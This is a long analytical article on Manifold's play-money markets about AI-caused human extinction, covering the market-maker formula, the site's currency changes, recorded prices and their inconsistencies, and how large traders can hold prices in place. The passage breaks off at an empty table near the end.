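# Play-money markets on AI-caused human extinction at Manifold

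## How Manifold works and what its extinction markets ask

Manifold is a prediction market website where people bet on future events with play money. Users buy and sell shares that pay out if an event happens, and the price of a share serves as a forecast of the event. Users can buy the site's currency, mana (written Ṁ), with real money but can't turn it back into cash. Any user can post a question. Several have asked whether artificial intelligence will wipe out humanity, and hundreds of people have traded on the answer. The two most prominent of these markets have deadlines of 2030 and 2100.

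If AI kills everyone, nobody will be left to collect the payout on YES shares, so a trader who is sure of extinction gains nothing by holding them to the end. Manifold displays each price as a percentage chance, which readers naturally take as an estimate of how likely extinction is, but it is unclear what a price formed under these conditions measures.

### Shares, prices and resolution

A yes/no market on Manifold has two kinds of share. A YES share pays Ṁ1 if the question resolves YES and nothing otherwise, and a NO share does the reverse. Exactly one of them will pay, so a YES share and a NO share together are always worth Ṁ1. When a trader holds both kinds, Manifold exchanges each pair for that amount of mana. If a YES share costs Ṁ0.14, the site displays the market at 14%.

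Manifold's FAQ, in a copy from April 2026, gives the standard argument for treating such a price as a probability. If a share costs 0.50 and a trader thinks the true chance is 60%, the trader expects to gain 0.10 per share and buys, which pushes the price up. If the price goes too high, other traders have the same incentive to push it back down. Traders can also profit without waiting for the event. One who buys YES at 10% and sells at 20% a week later keeps the difference, whatever the outcome. Selling early is the only way most of today's adult traders will ever profit from a question about the year 2100.

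New users get Ṁ1,000. They can earn more by trading well, keeping up a daily prediction streak or recruiting friends, and they can buy more. The site also lends mana against a trader's holdings, under rules that have changed over the years.

The person who posts a question on Manifold also decides its outcome, which the site calls resolving the market. When the site launched, James Grugett, one of its founders, presented this as the project's main novelty. His example was a market on whether a date would go well, judged by the person who went on it. He admitted that a creator could be dishonest, or that traders might disagree with the verdict and have no recourse. Moderators have since gained the power to overturn a resolution, but Manifold reserves it for exceptional circumstances and otherwise lets creators use their own judgment. Moderators and staff can also cancel a market, in which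 case everyone gets their stake back and the site takes back any profit traders had already made by selling.

Trading stops on a market's closing date, and holders must then keep their positions until the creator resolves the market. If no humans were left by an extinction market's closing date but the servers were still running, the market would presumably close and never be resolved.

Grugett also explained why he expected bets to work better than a poll. Traders wager a scarce currency, and "those proven right live on to make future bets", while people who bet badly lose influence. That is a reasonable account of how a market weeds out poor forecasters on most questions, but it fails for human extinction, because anyone who correctly bet YES would be dead.

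### How a purchase moves the price

Every market has an automated market maker, a pool of shares plus a formula for trading against it, so a trader who wants YES shares does not have to find someone who wants NO. The creator's fee for opening the market fills the pool at the start, and anyone can add mana later as a subsidy. Subsidisers cannot withdraw their mana before the market resolves. They then get back whatever is left, and should expect to lose some of what they put in.

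The formula appears in Manifold's *Guide to Market Types*, part of the site's documentation from 2022. Yes/no markets created after 15 March of that year hold constant a weighted geometric mean of the two sides of the pool. If the pool contains *y* YES shares and *n* NO shares, every trade has to leave this quantity unchanged:

$$k = y^{p}\,n^{1-p}$$

The weight *p* is the probability the creator chose when opening the market. *Manifold should do anything other than throwing away excess shares* (2025), a post by a user of the site, says the rule was still in use in October 2025. It adds that when someone subsidises an existing pool, the site adjusts *p* so that the new mana is not wasted.

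The price of the next sliver of a YES share follows from the rule by a line of calculus:

$$\text{price} = \frac{p\,n}{p\,n + (1-p)\,y}$$

Each mana in the opening fee creates one YES share and one NO share, so a new pool holds equal numbers of both. Because *y* equals *n*, the price starts at *p*, the creator's opening estimate. As traders buy YES, the pool holds fewer YES shares and the price rises.

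The arithmetic is easiest when *p* is one half, because *y* times *n* then stays fixed and the price is *n* divided by *n* + *y*. *prediction_market*, an open-source code library that reimplements Manifold's mechanism, gives the steps for this case. In an invented market whose pool holds 900 YES shares and 100 NO shares, the price is 100/1,000, or 10%, and the product is 90,000. A trader spends Ṁ50 on YES (ignoring fees).

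1. The market maker converts the Ṁ50 into 50 YES shares and 50 NO shares and adds them to the pool, which now holds 950 YES and 150 NO.
2. The product has to come back to 90,000. With 150 NO shares in the pool, that leaves room for 600 YES shares.
3. The remaining 350 YES shares go to the trader.

The trader has paid about Ṁ0.14 a share on average, and the price has doubled to 150/750, or 20%. The same purchase in a pool ten times as large would move the price much less.

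| | Pool of 900 YES and 100 NO | Pool of 9,000 YES and 1,000 NO |
|---|---|---|
| Price before | 10% | 10% |
| Mana spent on YES | Ṁ50 | Ṁ50 |
| YES shares received | 350 | 479 |
| Average cost per share | Ṁ0.143 | Ṁ0.104 |
| Price after | 20% | 10.9% |

Doubling the price in the larger pool would take Ṁ500. The formula scales with the size of the pool, so a pool with ten times the shares takes ten times the mana for the same price change. This makes it harder for one person to move the price in a well-funded market.

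Pushing the price back down takes more mana. The small market now stands at 20%, and a sceptic who wants to return it to 10% has to spend Ṁ300 on NO shares, six times what the first trader spent to raise it. That buys 350 NO shares, which pay Ṁ350 if the market resolves NO, a profit of Ṁ50. NO shares are expensive whenever the event looks unlikely, so pushing a low price lower always ties up a lot of mana for a small gain. On a question that runs to 2100, the sceptic would wait more than seventy years for a return of about 17%.

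Traders can also leave standing offers, called limit orders. Manifold fills each new trade from these orders first and uses the market maker only when they run out. Suppose that in the earlier example of the small market at 10%, somebody has left an order to buy NO at that price with Ṁ900 behind it. Each NO share costs Ṁ0.90, so the order covers 1,000 shares. The trader who arrives with Ṁ50 now gets 500 YES shares at exactly Ṁ0.10 each, and the displayed chance does not move. YES buyers would have to spend Ṁ100 to use up the order. A large enough order can therefore hold a market at one number for a long time while people trade against it, and the price chart will show only a flat line.

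### The company and its currency

Austin Chen and the brothers James and Stephen Grugett founded Manifold in December 2021, with early money from a grant programme run by the blog Astral Codex Ten. For the first two years, one dollar bought 100 mana, the site's play money, and according to Manifold's *Community FAQ* (2022), users could redeem mana at the same rate only as a donation, which the company would pay to a charity for them.

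In *Why pivot* (2024), Manifold told its users bluntly that the site was not working as a business. Users had bought about $130,000 worth of mana, while the company was on course to pay out more than $500,000 in donations, most of it from a grant. Manifold planned to offer cash prizes, which meant treating mana as a debt it might have to pay, and it decided to lower mana's value from 100 to the dollar to 1,000 to the dollar. *You probably want to donate any Manifold currency this week*, an April 2024 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, urged holders to give their mana away while the old rate still applied. Amounts of mana from before and after the change are therefore not comparable in dollars, which matters when a market's trading volume spans both periods.

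Manifold offered the cash prizes through what Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 5/13/24* (2024) called a "sweepstakes loophole" in American gambling law. It gave selected markets a second version, on the same page and with the same question, that used a separate currency called sweepcash. Winners could withdraw their winnings as real money. Only residents of eligible American states who had proved their identity could take part. Every market remained a mana market by default.

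In a letter to investors dated 6 March 2025, Stephen Grugett, by then chief executive, reported that Manifold had shut down the sweepstakes after less than a year and gone back to play money. Fewer people had used them than the company hoped, and the second currency had made the site confusing. Competitors such as Kalshi, a regulated real-money exchange, were also better placed now that American regulators had stopped blocking markets on elections and sports. Grugett wrote that Manifold now aimed to become the leading platform for forecasting AI.

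Mana has been play money ever since. Manifold's *Anthropic IPO Market Cap (MNX)*, a market page from 18 November 2026, still offers new users Ṁ1,000 and directs anyone who wants to trade the question for real money to a different venue, MNX.

### The extinction markets

The largest of the extinction markets is "Will AI wipe out humanity before the year 2100", by a user named James Dillard. In June 2026 Accrue's *Manifold Creator*, a third-party tracker, listed it as open at 14%, with 814 traders and a volume of 4.2 million mana (Ṁ), which the tracker displays with a dollar sign. At the purchase rate Manifold set in 2024, that much mana would cost about 4,200 dollars. Most of Dillard's other markets concern basketball and American politics, and none of them has drawn half as many traders.

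The title requires that humanity be gone before 2100 begins and that AI be the cause. The second condition is harder to judge. A machine that sets out to kill everyone and succeeds would clearly meet it. It is less clear whether AI "wiped out humanity" if a person releases a virus that an AI system helped to design, an automated command system starts a nuclear war, or people stop having children in an economy that no longer needs them. On Manifold, the market's creator decides how to interpret such cases.

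Martin Randall, another user, runs a market on AI and extinction with a deadline of 2030. Traders have a much shorter wait, but they still face the same problem of attributing the cause.

A user who goes by jack avoided that problem with "Will humanity go extinct before 2030", which counts extinction from any cause. "If at least one human is alive on Jan 1, 2030", the question resolves NO, so NO holders would collect even if a catastrophe killed everybody except a few hundred people in a bunker.

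jack borrowed the definition of "human" from Metaculus, a forecasting site where people submit probabilities without betting. A human is a biological creature that either descends from the humans of around the year 2000, through an unbroken chain of live births from mothers, or could have viable offspring with them. The definition excludes AI systems, emulations of human minds running on computers ("ems"), and genetically engineered beings of another species raised in artificial wombs. Humans anywhere in the observable universe, such as in a colony on Mars, are enough for the market to resolve NO.

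The borrowed definition counts only living humans "who are known to the entities operating Metaculus", which would seem to leave out a survivor whom nobody has found, but jack's own opening sentence has no such limit. The definition also mentions the multiverse. One commenter pointed out that this could have sent the probability to zero without the word "observable", and jack admitted to being confused by that part too.

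These three questions overlap, which limits their prices relative to one another. If AI kills every human before 2030, humanity has gone extinct before 2030 and AI has wiped it out before 2100. So if "humanity" means the same thing in each market, extinction from any cause before 2030 and extinction from AI before 2100 must each be at least as likely as extinction from AI before 2030.

Manifold's markets can differ on what counts as human extinction. Suppose that by some future date everybody has moved into a computer and no biological humans are left. In a comment on the any-cause market, jack wrote that this would count as a YES and that people who had bet on YES would collect their mana, provided Manifold still existed. Few people would describe that future as humanity being wiped out. In a smaller Manifold market, *If humanity survives to 2100, what will experts believe…*, "humanity"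 includes any non-biological successors that humans voluntarily turned into, so the same uploaded population would count as having survived.

The rule jack wrote covers only the NO outcome, not an ordinary extinction with no uploads. Randall objected that the title would lead traders to expect a YES if everyone died. jack agreed with that reading but would not promise that anyone would be able to resolve the question that way. Randall replied that nobody could guarantee a NO resolution either, since many things could happen before 2030, and jack conceded that almost every question on the site assumes that Manifold will continue to exist.

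Randall's reply matters more for the markets with distant deadlines. For a market to resolve NO in 2100, Manifold, which is five years old, must still be running more than seventy years from now, with someone authorized to resolve it. Randall asked the creator of the market about what experts will believe in 2100 how it should resolve if the creator was dead by then. The creator replied, in effect, that whoever was in charge would settle it. Moderators or staff could do the same for Dillard's market. Even so, a NO share in a 2100 market is partly a bet that Manifold will last, which has nothing to do with AI.

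Other users have posted variations, some not entirely serious. Scrooge McDuck, in *Scrooge McDuck's Shortform*, a series of short posts on the forum LessWrong, gives "Will AI wipe out humanity by 2040?" as an example of a common kind of Manifold question, and thinks such markets trade more like opinion polls. A list called *AI Doom Markets* includes one by Lars Doucet on whether AI will wipe out all biological life on Earth before 2100. This is a stricter test than human extinction because every microbe must die too, but also a looser one because the market could resolve YES even if humans survived off the planet.

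The same list includes Jonathan Ray's market "If AI wipes out humanity, will it resolve applicable markets correctly?" The question follows from Manifold's rules, because if every creator and moderator were dead, only the AI could resolve any market, including Ray's. Many of the markets on the list have little mana in their pools, so a single trader with a few hundred mana can set the price.

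## The recorded prices and whether they are consistent

Manifold charts the price of every market, but few people outside the site have recorded the extinction markets' prices on particular dates. These dated prices run from spring 2023 to June 2026, and they fell a long way over that period for both the 2030 and the 2100 deadline. There are also enough prices to check whether they are consistent, since some of these events can't be more likely than others.

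### The prices on record

The oldest figure is a 25% chance that AI would wipe out humanity before 2100, given in *The AI Forecast*, a round-up of AI predictions by the data newsletter Stat Significant. The article doesn't name the site that supplied the number, but its wording nearly matches the title of Dillard's market at Manifold, which is the likely source. The article describes a fake picture of the pope and a chatbot's bar exam result as recent news and refers to Time's 2022 Person of the Year award "in December", which places it around April 2023.

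Around June 2023, a Manifold employee wrote that the market on extinction before 2030, presumably Randall's, seemed fairly stable at 25%. The employee saw buyers on both sides and no huge limit orders holding the price in place. The employee worried about how many YES shares one trader owned, but otherwise thought the price reasonably reflected what Manifold's users believed.

*Probability of AI-Caused Disaster*, a LessWrong post from about the start of 2025, gives a larger set of prices. By then Randall's market stood at 5%. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher who thinks extinction highly likely, had opened another market with the same 2030 deadline, which stood at 13%. If humanity is still around in 2027, Yudkowsky's market is cancelled and traders get their stakes back. Markets with deadlines of 2060, 2080, 2100 and 2150 were all at 12% or 13%.

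The newest price for an extinction market is the 14% that Accrue displayed for Dillard's market on 12 June 2026. For comparison, two small Manifold markets cover lesser disasters. *Before 2030 AI causes death of more than 5% of humans*, which covers that many deaths in under three months, was at 5% in a copy of the page from March 2025. *Before what year will a Rogue Artificial Intelligence cause at least 1 million deaths?* had 3% on the years up to 2030 in a copy from February 2026.

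| Date | Market | Price | Traders | Volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About April 2023 | AI wipes out humanity before 2100 (probably Dillard's) | 25% | – | – |
| About June 2023 | AI wipes out humanity before 2030 (presumably Randall's) | 25% | – | – |
| 2023 | Extinction from any cause before 2030 (jack's) | apparently 14% | – | – |
| Early 2025 | AI wipes out humanity before 2030 (Randall's) | 5% | – | – |
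| Early 2025 | AI wipes out humanity before 2030 (Yudkowsky's) | 13% | – | – |
| Early 2025 | AI wipes out humanity before 2060, 2080, 2100 and 2150 (four markets) | 12–13% | – | – |
| March 2025 | AI kills over 5% of humans within three months, before 2030 | 5% | 7 | Ṁ605 |
| February 2026 | Rogue AI kills a million people, by 2030 | 3% | 8 | Ṁ338 |
| June 2026 | AI wipes out humanity before 2100 (Dillard's) | 14% | 814 | Ṁ4.2 million |

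This record has large gaps. The first of these prices came after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so they can't show whether the release moved the markets. The heads of the leading AI companies signed a public statement on extinction risk in May 2023, between the two AI prices from that year, but one of those prices is for 2100 and the other for 2030, so comparing them can't show whether prices jumped. The next firmly dated figure is from the start of 2025, and there is none for the 2030 extinction markets after that.

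The record also stops just before extinction became major news. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that a resignation post by the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon drew more than 110 million views in September 2026. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, publicly backed Coxon and put the odds of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%. Dillard's market, which covers a period about seven times as long, had stood at 14% three months earlier. It is unknown whether Manifold's traders reacted to the news.

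### Extinction from AI and extinction from any cause

jack's any-cause market should never trade below Randall's, and yet in 2023 it did. jack pointed this out in the comments at Manifold and was "not at all surprised". Another exchange on the same page treats 14% as the any-cause price. If Randall's market was near 25% at the time, the gap was about eleven points, though the two figures may be months apart.

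Differences in wording could explain some of the gap. If AI left only a few hundred survivors, Randall might decide that humanity had been wiped out, while jack would have to resolve NO. But traders would have to think this kind of near-extinction almost as likely as complete extinction to justify an eleven-point gap. jack's market also resolves YES if nuclear war or a pandemic causes extinction, or if the whole population is uploaded, which should raise its price relative to Randall's.

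jack's own explanation had two parts. One was the conjunction fallacy, the tendency to find a specific story more believable than a general claim that contains it. "AI wipes out humanity" suggests a story in a way that "humanity goes extinct" does not. The other was that traders have the wrong incentives on questions about extinction.

On most subjects, a trader who notices two prices in an impossible order can profit by correcting them. With AI-caused extinction at 25% and extinction from any cause at 14%, the trader would buy a NO share in the AI market for Ṁ0.75 and a YES share in the any-cause market for Ṁ0.14, spending Ṁ0.89 in total.

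| What happens before 2030 | NO on AI pays | YES on any cause pays | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity survives | Ṁ1 | Ṁ0 | Ṁ1 |
| AI kills everyone | Ṁ0 | Ṁ1 | Ṁ1 |
| Something else kills everyone | Ṁ1 | Ṁ1 | Ṁ2 |

On paper the pair always returns at least Ṁ1, for a sure profit of Ṁ0.11. But the YES share pays only when everyone is dead (leaving aside jack's case of the uploaded population), so a trader who cares about collecting would buy only the NO share and make Ṁ0.25 if humanity survives. Hardly anyone therefore has a reason to bid the any-cause price up to the AI price. The gap can close only if traders push the AI price down, which they would do for the ordinary profit on NO, whether or not they had looked at jack's market.

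Even the lower of the two prices struck some commenters as far too high. One argued that nuclear winter would probably leave survivors, that it was hard to see how AI would kill everyone within seven years, and that total extinction was perhaps ten times less likely than a catastrophe. jack replied that 14% was high but not absurd, and multiplied together a series of forecasts from Metaculus:

1. a 50% chance of weakly general AI by the beginning of 2027;
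2. a 48% chance of superintelligence within three years after that;
3. a 50% chance that the transition to a world with superintelligence goes badly;
4. a 75% chance that an AI catastrophe, if it kills at least a tenth of humanity, kills at least 95%;
5. a 40% chance that a collapse of that size ends in extinction.

The product is 3.6%. jack thought the true figure should be much higher because the steps are correlated. If AI progresses quickly at one stage, it will probably do so at the next. That is a fair point about the method, but the chain allows superintelligence to arrive as late as the start of 2030, which leaves no time for it to kill anyone before the deadline.

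The first two steps also imply a rough upper limit on Randall's price. They give about a 24% chance of superintelligence by 2030, or somewhat more with jack's correction. A 14% chance of extinction would require superintelligence to kill everyone before the deadline in more than half of those cases. A 25% chance would require this in practically all of them, unless weaker AI systems could also cause extinction. Few people would defend that, so the AI price in mid-2023 looks too high even for someone who took the danger seriously.

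jack complained that Metaculus forecasts of extinction contradicted each other too. More recent numbers from the site look like an example at first. A question from lbiii (2024), in *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000*, had a community forecast of 2% from 76 forecasters in October 2025. A month later, the forecast on a question by jzima (2017) about human extinction by 2100 from any cause was 1%. But 4,000 survivors are not an extinct species, so both forecasts can be right. *Probability of AI-Caused Disaster* cites a median estimate of 4,169 for the smallest population that a species needs to survive in the wild, which suggests that many such remnants would die out, though not necessarily by 2100. The forecasts are also rounded to whole percentages, and at this level rounding alone could account for most of the difference.

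Metaculus is more useful for comparing levels. Its 2% forecast covers a slightly broader event than Dillard's market does, yet Dillard's price eight months later was seven times as high. According to jack, experts and experienced forecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gave estimates between 1% and 6% for extinction by 2100.

Manifold's early 2025 prices contain another apparent reversal. Yudkowsky's market priced extinction from AI before 2030 at 13%, while the small market on AI killing more than 5% of humans before 2030 was at 5% in March. AI could hardly wipe out humanity in that time without killing 5% of people within some three-month period.

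A commenter on the smaller market, apparently Yudkowsky, explained its 5% price by saying that in most cases where AI kills that many people, it kills everyone, and the market would never pay. The commenter therefore priced only the case in which half a billion people die and Manifold still settles its bets. If other traders reasoned the same way, the 5% was not an estimate of the probability of the event in the title. However, with seven traders and Ṁ605 of volume, the price may reflect little more than the last person's purchase.

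Markets with few traders can have inconsistent prices even when the winners would be alive to collect. In early 2025, in a set of Manifold questions on smaller AI disasters, at least 10,000 deaths was priced at 56% and at least 1,000 deaths at 55%. Both prices can't be right, because any disaster that kills at least 10,000 people also kills at least 1,000. Each question had fewer than fifteen traders, so a one-point error means very little. The eleven-point gap between the any-cause and AI markets is harder to attribute to neglect.

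### Earlier and later deadlines

A 2100 market should likewise never trade below a 2030 market on the same day. The two prices from 2023 are both 25%, but they come from different months. Taken together, they would imply no risk between 2030 and 2100. It would be surprising if traders on average believed that, though some people believe something close to it because they expect the first superintelligent systems either to kill everyone quickly or to turn out to be safe.

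Whether the early 2025 prices are consistent depends on which 2030 market one uses. Randall's 5% is well below the 12% or 13% for the later deadlines. Yudkowsky's 13% equals the highest of those prices and is one percentage point above the lowest, an inconsistency small enough that it could be due to rounding.

The difference between the two 2030 markets is a bigger problem. Randall and Yudkowsky asked nearly the same question, yet the price in Yudkowsky's market was more than two and a half times the price in Randall's. The LessWrong post suggests that people who share Yudkowsky's views were more likely to find his market. It also attributes part of the gap to incentives. In Randall's market, NO holders profit if humanity survives, so traders have a reason to buy NO, which pushes the price down. Yudkowsky designed his market to avoid this by returning only the stake to traders who hold NO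 until the market is cancelled.

Traders could not easily have closed this gap either. Buying NO in Yudkowsky's market at Ṁ0.87 and YES in Randall's at Ṁ0.05 would guarantee Ṁ1 for Ṁ0.92 if Yudkowsky's market paid NO holders when humanity survived. Instead, it refunds their Ṁ0.87 in 2027, and Randall's YES share expires worthless three years later. The trader would therefore lose Ṁ0.05 if humanity survived, and nobody would be left to collect a payout if it did not.

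Moving the deadline from 2060 to 2150 added at most one point to the price. The LessWrong post concludes that forecasters don't expect AI to wipe out humanity between those years. That may be right, but the prices would also be this close if traders had never thought about the difference. A person who believed the 2150 price was five points too low would have to wait more than a century for the question to settle, and the user Scrooge McDuck points out that mana earns better returns elsewhere. Another user, Nick Allen, has posted versions for 2200, 2300 and so on up to 3000, but few people have traded on them.

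### What quiet years should do to a price

Every year that passes without a catastrophe leaves less time for one before the deadline, so the price should drift down if nothing else changes. How fast it falls depends on when people expect the danger to come. The simplest assumption is that each year carries the same risk.

In mid-June 2023 the 2030 market had about six and a half years to run. A price of 25% means a 75% chance of getting through all of them, which works out at a 4.3% risk of extinction each year. In general, if a market starts at price *p* with *N* years to go, then with *n* years left the price should be

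$$1 - (1-p)^{n/N}$$

By December 2026 a little over three years remain before 2030, so the formula gives about 12.5%. The 2100 market has so much time left that a few years without extinction should barely change its price.

| Date | 2030 at constant risk | 2030 recorded | 2100 at constant risk | 2100 recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring and June 2023 | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Early 2025 | 19% | 5% (Randall's), 13% (Yudkowsky's) | 24% | 12–13% |
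| June 2026 | 14% | – | 24% | 14% |
| December 2026 | about 12.5% | – | 24% | – |

Randall's market fell much faster than the formula predicts. A price of 5% with almost five years to go amounts to a risk of about 1% a year, less than a quarter of the rate in 2023. If traders have kept to that lower rate, the price in December 2026 would be around 3% rather than 12.5%. The only similar figure from 2026, the 3% for a rogue AI killing a million people by 2030, is consistent with that estimate. However, that market has eight traders and excludes any disaster whose operators knew the risk and ignored it.

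A faster fall doesn't have to be a mistake. The risk may be uneven, and if traders in 2023 had expected the danger to come almost at once, surviving the first year and a half would have been very good news. It is possible to work out how lopsided their expectations would have had to be. Call *F* the chance they gave in June 2023 to extinction before early 2025. For the price to go from 25% to 5% through survival alone,

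$$\frac{0.25 - F}{1 - F} = 0.05$$

which makes *F* about 21%. Traders would have had to put 21 of their 25 points on the first twenty months and only four on the five years that followed.

Hardly anyone seems to have expected that. The forecast that jack quoted in 2023 gave even weakly general AI only a 50% chance of arriving by the beginning of 2027. In early 2025, Metaculus forecasters thought an AI catastrophe, if one happened, was most likely between 2027 and 2030. On that schedule, very little of the risk falls in the first twenty months, and Randall's price should have stayed close to 25%. The constant-risk formula therefore probably understates how much of the fall needs another explanation.

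The price may have fallen because traders changed their minds. They had seen much more capable models come into wide use without a catastrophe, and could reasonably have decided that such systems were less dangerous than they had feared, or that dangerous ones were further away. But a price can also fall without anyone changing their mind. Pessimists may sell their shares or leave the site, new sceptics may join, and a change in Manifold's loan rules can change the cost of holding a NO share for years. The price history alone can't separate these causes.

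The fall in the 2100 price is good evidence that something besides the passing of time lowered it. Under constant risk, the price should have fallen by less than a percentage point by early 2025, but it roughly halved (assuming the newsletter's 25% came from Manifold).

The calendar explanation does not fit the recorded prices even if traders in 2023 put all the risk before 2030, as the two equal prices suggested. The 2100 price would then follow the 2030 column of the table, which falls to 14% in June 2026. That is exactly where Dillard's market stood, but the match is a coincidence, because the same column has 19% for early 2025, when the recorded price was 12% or 13%. By then, Randall's 5% also showed that much of the risk implied by the longer markets lay after 2030.

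Between early 2025 and June 2026 the 2100 price also went up by a point or two. Uneventful years can't explain the rise, because the market's deadline is fixed. Traders may have become slightly more worried, or someone may simply have bought YES shares.

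## Who traded, and whether a large trader can hold the price

The price of an extinction market depends on who trades in it and how much mana they have. A commenter on *AI Doom Markets* called many of these markets "mana-weighted polls", in which each person's opinion counts in proportion to the mana they stake.

The result can be very different from that of an ordinary poll. In an invented example, 99 traders each stake Ṁ1,000 and put the chance of extinction at 2%, while one trader stakes Ṁ50,000 and puts it at 40%. The average is 2.4% if each trader counts equally, but 14.8% if their estimates are weighted by the mana they staked. The weighted figure is close to the actual price of Dillard's market.

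### The traders

As of June 2026, the volume of Dillard's 2100 market averaged about Ṁ5,200 for each of its 814 traders, more than five times a new user's starting balance. The average was about Ṁ740 in Dillard's second-largest market, on the 2026 basketball championship, which Accrue also tracks. Small accounts could have reached the extinction market's average by trading the same mana back and forth for years, but it is more likely that much richer accounts produced most of the volume. Volume doesn't show who owns the shares now, because somebody who buys a large number of YES shares and sells them the next day adds to the volume but ends up with none of them.

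These traders come from an unusual population. *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (Rasooly and Rozzi, 2025) reports that Manifold had around 10,000 active users in December 2023, when the paper's experiment on the site began. It cites an informal survey in which most respondents were men, most lived in the United States, and Democratic voters far outnumbered Republican ones. Most also sympathised with or took an interest in the rationalist movement, which grew up around the forum LessWrong and has discussed the dangers of AI for well over a decade.

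*Survey Results Pt. 4*, a post by the user plasmabloggin, gives more answers, apparently from the same survey. About 150 people responded. One question was Newcomb's problem, a decision theory puzzle in which you can take either a closed box alone or both that box and a second one containing a thousand dollars. A very reliable predictor has put a million dollars in the closed box only if it foresaw that you would take that box alone. In the survey, 129 Manifold users would take only the closed box and 13 would take both. Professional philosophers lean slightly towards taking both, while taking one is the usual answer on LessWrong. Asked what happens after death, nine respondents expected a superintelligence or some other advanced technology to resurrect them, and eight expected heaven or hell.

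The respondents volunteered, so the survey may exaggerate how close Manifold is to the rationalists. Still, the extinction markets clearly draw on people who had thought about AI risk long before most of the public did, so the prices don't represent public opinion.

### How some accounts became rich

New users started with Ṁ500, according to an early guide on the EA Forum, but some accounts grew much larger. In May 2023 a user called Mira put more than Ṁ150,000 (about $1,500 at the time, and 300 times the starting balance) into one market.

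Manifold's founders hoped that traders would get rich by forecasting well, and some did, but a good trader could also profit by misleading others. In an interview that Manifold published, Joel Becker, then first on the site's leaderboard, described making Ṁ30,332 on a market that apparently concerned the size of charitable donations. Becker pushed part of the price down so that other traders would take it for "stupid pricing", and slowly bought back in. Becker later realised that a personal donation of about $4,000 would help decide the result.

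Other sources of mana had little to do with forecasting. In 2024 a long-standing user of the site listed several of them on the Effective Altruism Forum:

- Manifold paid bonuses to people whose questions attracted traders, whether or not the questions were useful.
- Users could set themselves tasks, open markets on whether they would finish them, and bet on themselves.
- Markets often stayed open after the answer was public, so anyone who read the news quickly could collect.
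- Some markets were about the betting itself, and traders won by guessing how much the richest users would spend. Manifold's users call these "whalebait".
- Several of the highest earners of all time turned out to have used puppet accounts.

Another frequent trader, who posts as Manifold user, replied that this was mostly out of date. The 2024 changes that cut mana's dollar value also made creators fund their own markets' pools. Manifold used to pay creators bonuses that inflated the supply of mana, but they now earn only a fee of 1.5% to 3% on trades. They also have a reason to close a market before the answer is known, because late traders would take the creator's own mana. According to this trader, trading on old news became about a tenth as profitable. The company also stopped lending mana then, and had already begun hiding whalebait from the site's listings.

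The critic answered that none of this took back the mana people already had. A Manifold user thought the leftover fortunes were too small to matter much. Leading traders such as jack and Joshua had about ten times the net worth of the richest creators who weren't also top traders. If that is right, most of the largest balances belonged to people who had forecast well on questions that resolved. We still wouldn't know which of them traded on extinction, or whether skill at predicting elections carries over to a question that has never been settled.

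Neither of them mentioned that the devaluation, which reduced the dollar value of existing balances, also made large new balances cheaper to buy. Buying enough mana to match Mira's Ṁ150,000 cost $1,500 before the change and $150 after it.

### Catnee and the 2030 market

The best-known large position in an extinction market belonged to a user called Catnee, who held YES shares in Randall's 2030 market. A Manifold employee had cited the market in an article, and a reader objected that its price could not even represent what traders believed on average. The employee defended the 25% price in 2023 but was worried by Catnee's position.

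The employee conceded that extinction markets were less reliable than others but argued that play money helped, because traders with nothing serious at stake might care more about answering honestly than about profit. The employee thought such a market would obviously never work with real money.

The employee had also pointed to the absence of huge limit orders, but that is weak evidence because an ordinary purchase moves the price at once and leaves no order behind. If nobody thinks trading the price back is worth the mana, the chart looks as flat as it would if everybody agreed. The buying on both sides is better evidence because it means some people other than Catnee were willing to trade at around 25%. Estimating the price without Catnee would require the number of shares and the size of the pool, which the employee didn't give.

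A large position doesn't necessarily make a price less accurate. *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Smart, Mark and colleagues, 2026) mentions a French trader who bet $45 million on Donald Trump in 2024 at Polymarket, a real-money site. The bet raised Trump's odds for a while, and Trump won. The result of an election is soon known, and a large trader who was wrong loses money. But if Catnee was right about human extinction by 2030, nobody will be alive to confirm it.

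Catnee's trading history gives some reason for doubt. According to a Manifold user, Catnee was the biggest winner in "Whales vs Minnows", the most notorious of the whalebait markets, and later lost all the winnings on bad predictions. The second-biggest winner, Marcus, remained the site's third-best trader even after Manifold stopped counting whalebait profits. So the poor forecaster eventually lost mana and the good one kept it, but this took time, and meanwhile the poor forecaster could move prices. It isn't clear whether Catnee bought the extinction shares with the whalebait winnings or won them later.

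Catnee's losses may also have contributed to the fall in Randall's price by early 2025, though this is speculation. YES shares bought at Ṁ0.25 would have lost four-fifths of their value by then, and if Catnee had to sell them, the sale would have pushed the price down further.

### Whether a few accounts set the price

The critic on the Effective Altruism Forum made the broader accusation that a few very rich users had fixed the price wherever they wanted it in a handful of long-term markets, often about AI extinction, even though they were almost certain to lose mana by doing so. The critic allowed that these users might mean well and be giving up their mana to draw attention to the danger, but argued that the result was still an oligarchy and a biased forecast. The critic named no accounts or particular markets.

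A Manifold user who disputed most of the post in detail did not dispute this part. On whether money improves forecasts of extinction, the user replied that the incentives "won't work for extinction risk markets on any platform because you'd be dead". The fact that bad traders lose their winnings is also less reassuring here, because a person who puts everything into YES on the 2100 market can hold those shares for the rest of their life without the market resolving against them.

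Small groups have held Manifold prices in place on other questions. In May 2023 a market asked whether a prominent new statement on AI risk would appear by the end of the month. Several traders had already seen the statement, and a few of them agreed not to buy above 55% so that they could keep buying shares at a low price without revealing what they knew. The site's top trader, jack, was 95% sure that somebody had inside information, but still put the chance at 55% on the day before publication and lost a lot of mana. The statement came out on 30 May, and the price rose sharply within minutes. The group's control lasted only until the facts became public, which will not happen in a market on human extinction while anyone is alive.

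The critic's claim that such traders are bound to lose applies only to those who hold the price up, because a trader who holds it down buys NO and will probably be paid. How much would it cost to hold an extinction price up?

A trader who places a Ṁ10,000 limit order to buy YES at 14% in Dillard's market is offering to buy about 71,400 shares. Sceptics can push the price below 14% only by filling the whole order. To do that, they have to buy the same number of NO shares at Ṁ0.86 each, which takes about Ṁ61,400, or six times as much mana as the large trader put in. The ratio is higher at lower prices. The following table shows the same calculation for three of the recorded prices, ignoring fees and loans. In each case the sceptics win the large trader's Ṁ10,000 if humanity survives.

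| Market and price | Mana needed to use up a Ṁ10,000 YES order | Sceptics' return at the deadline | Return per year |
|---|---|---|---|
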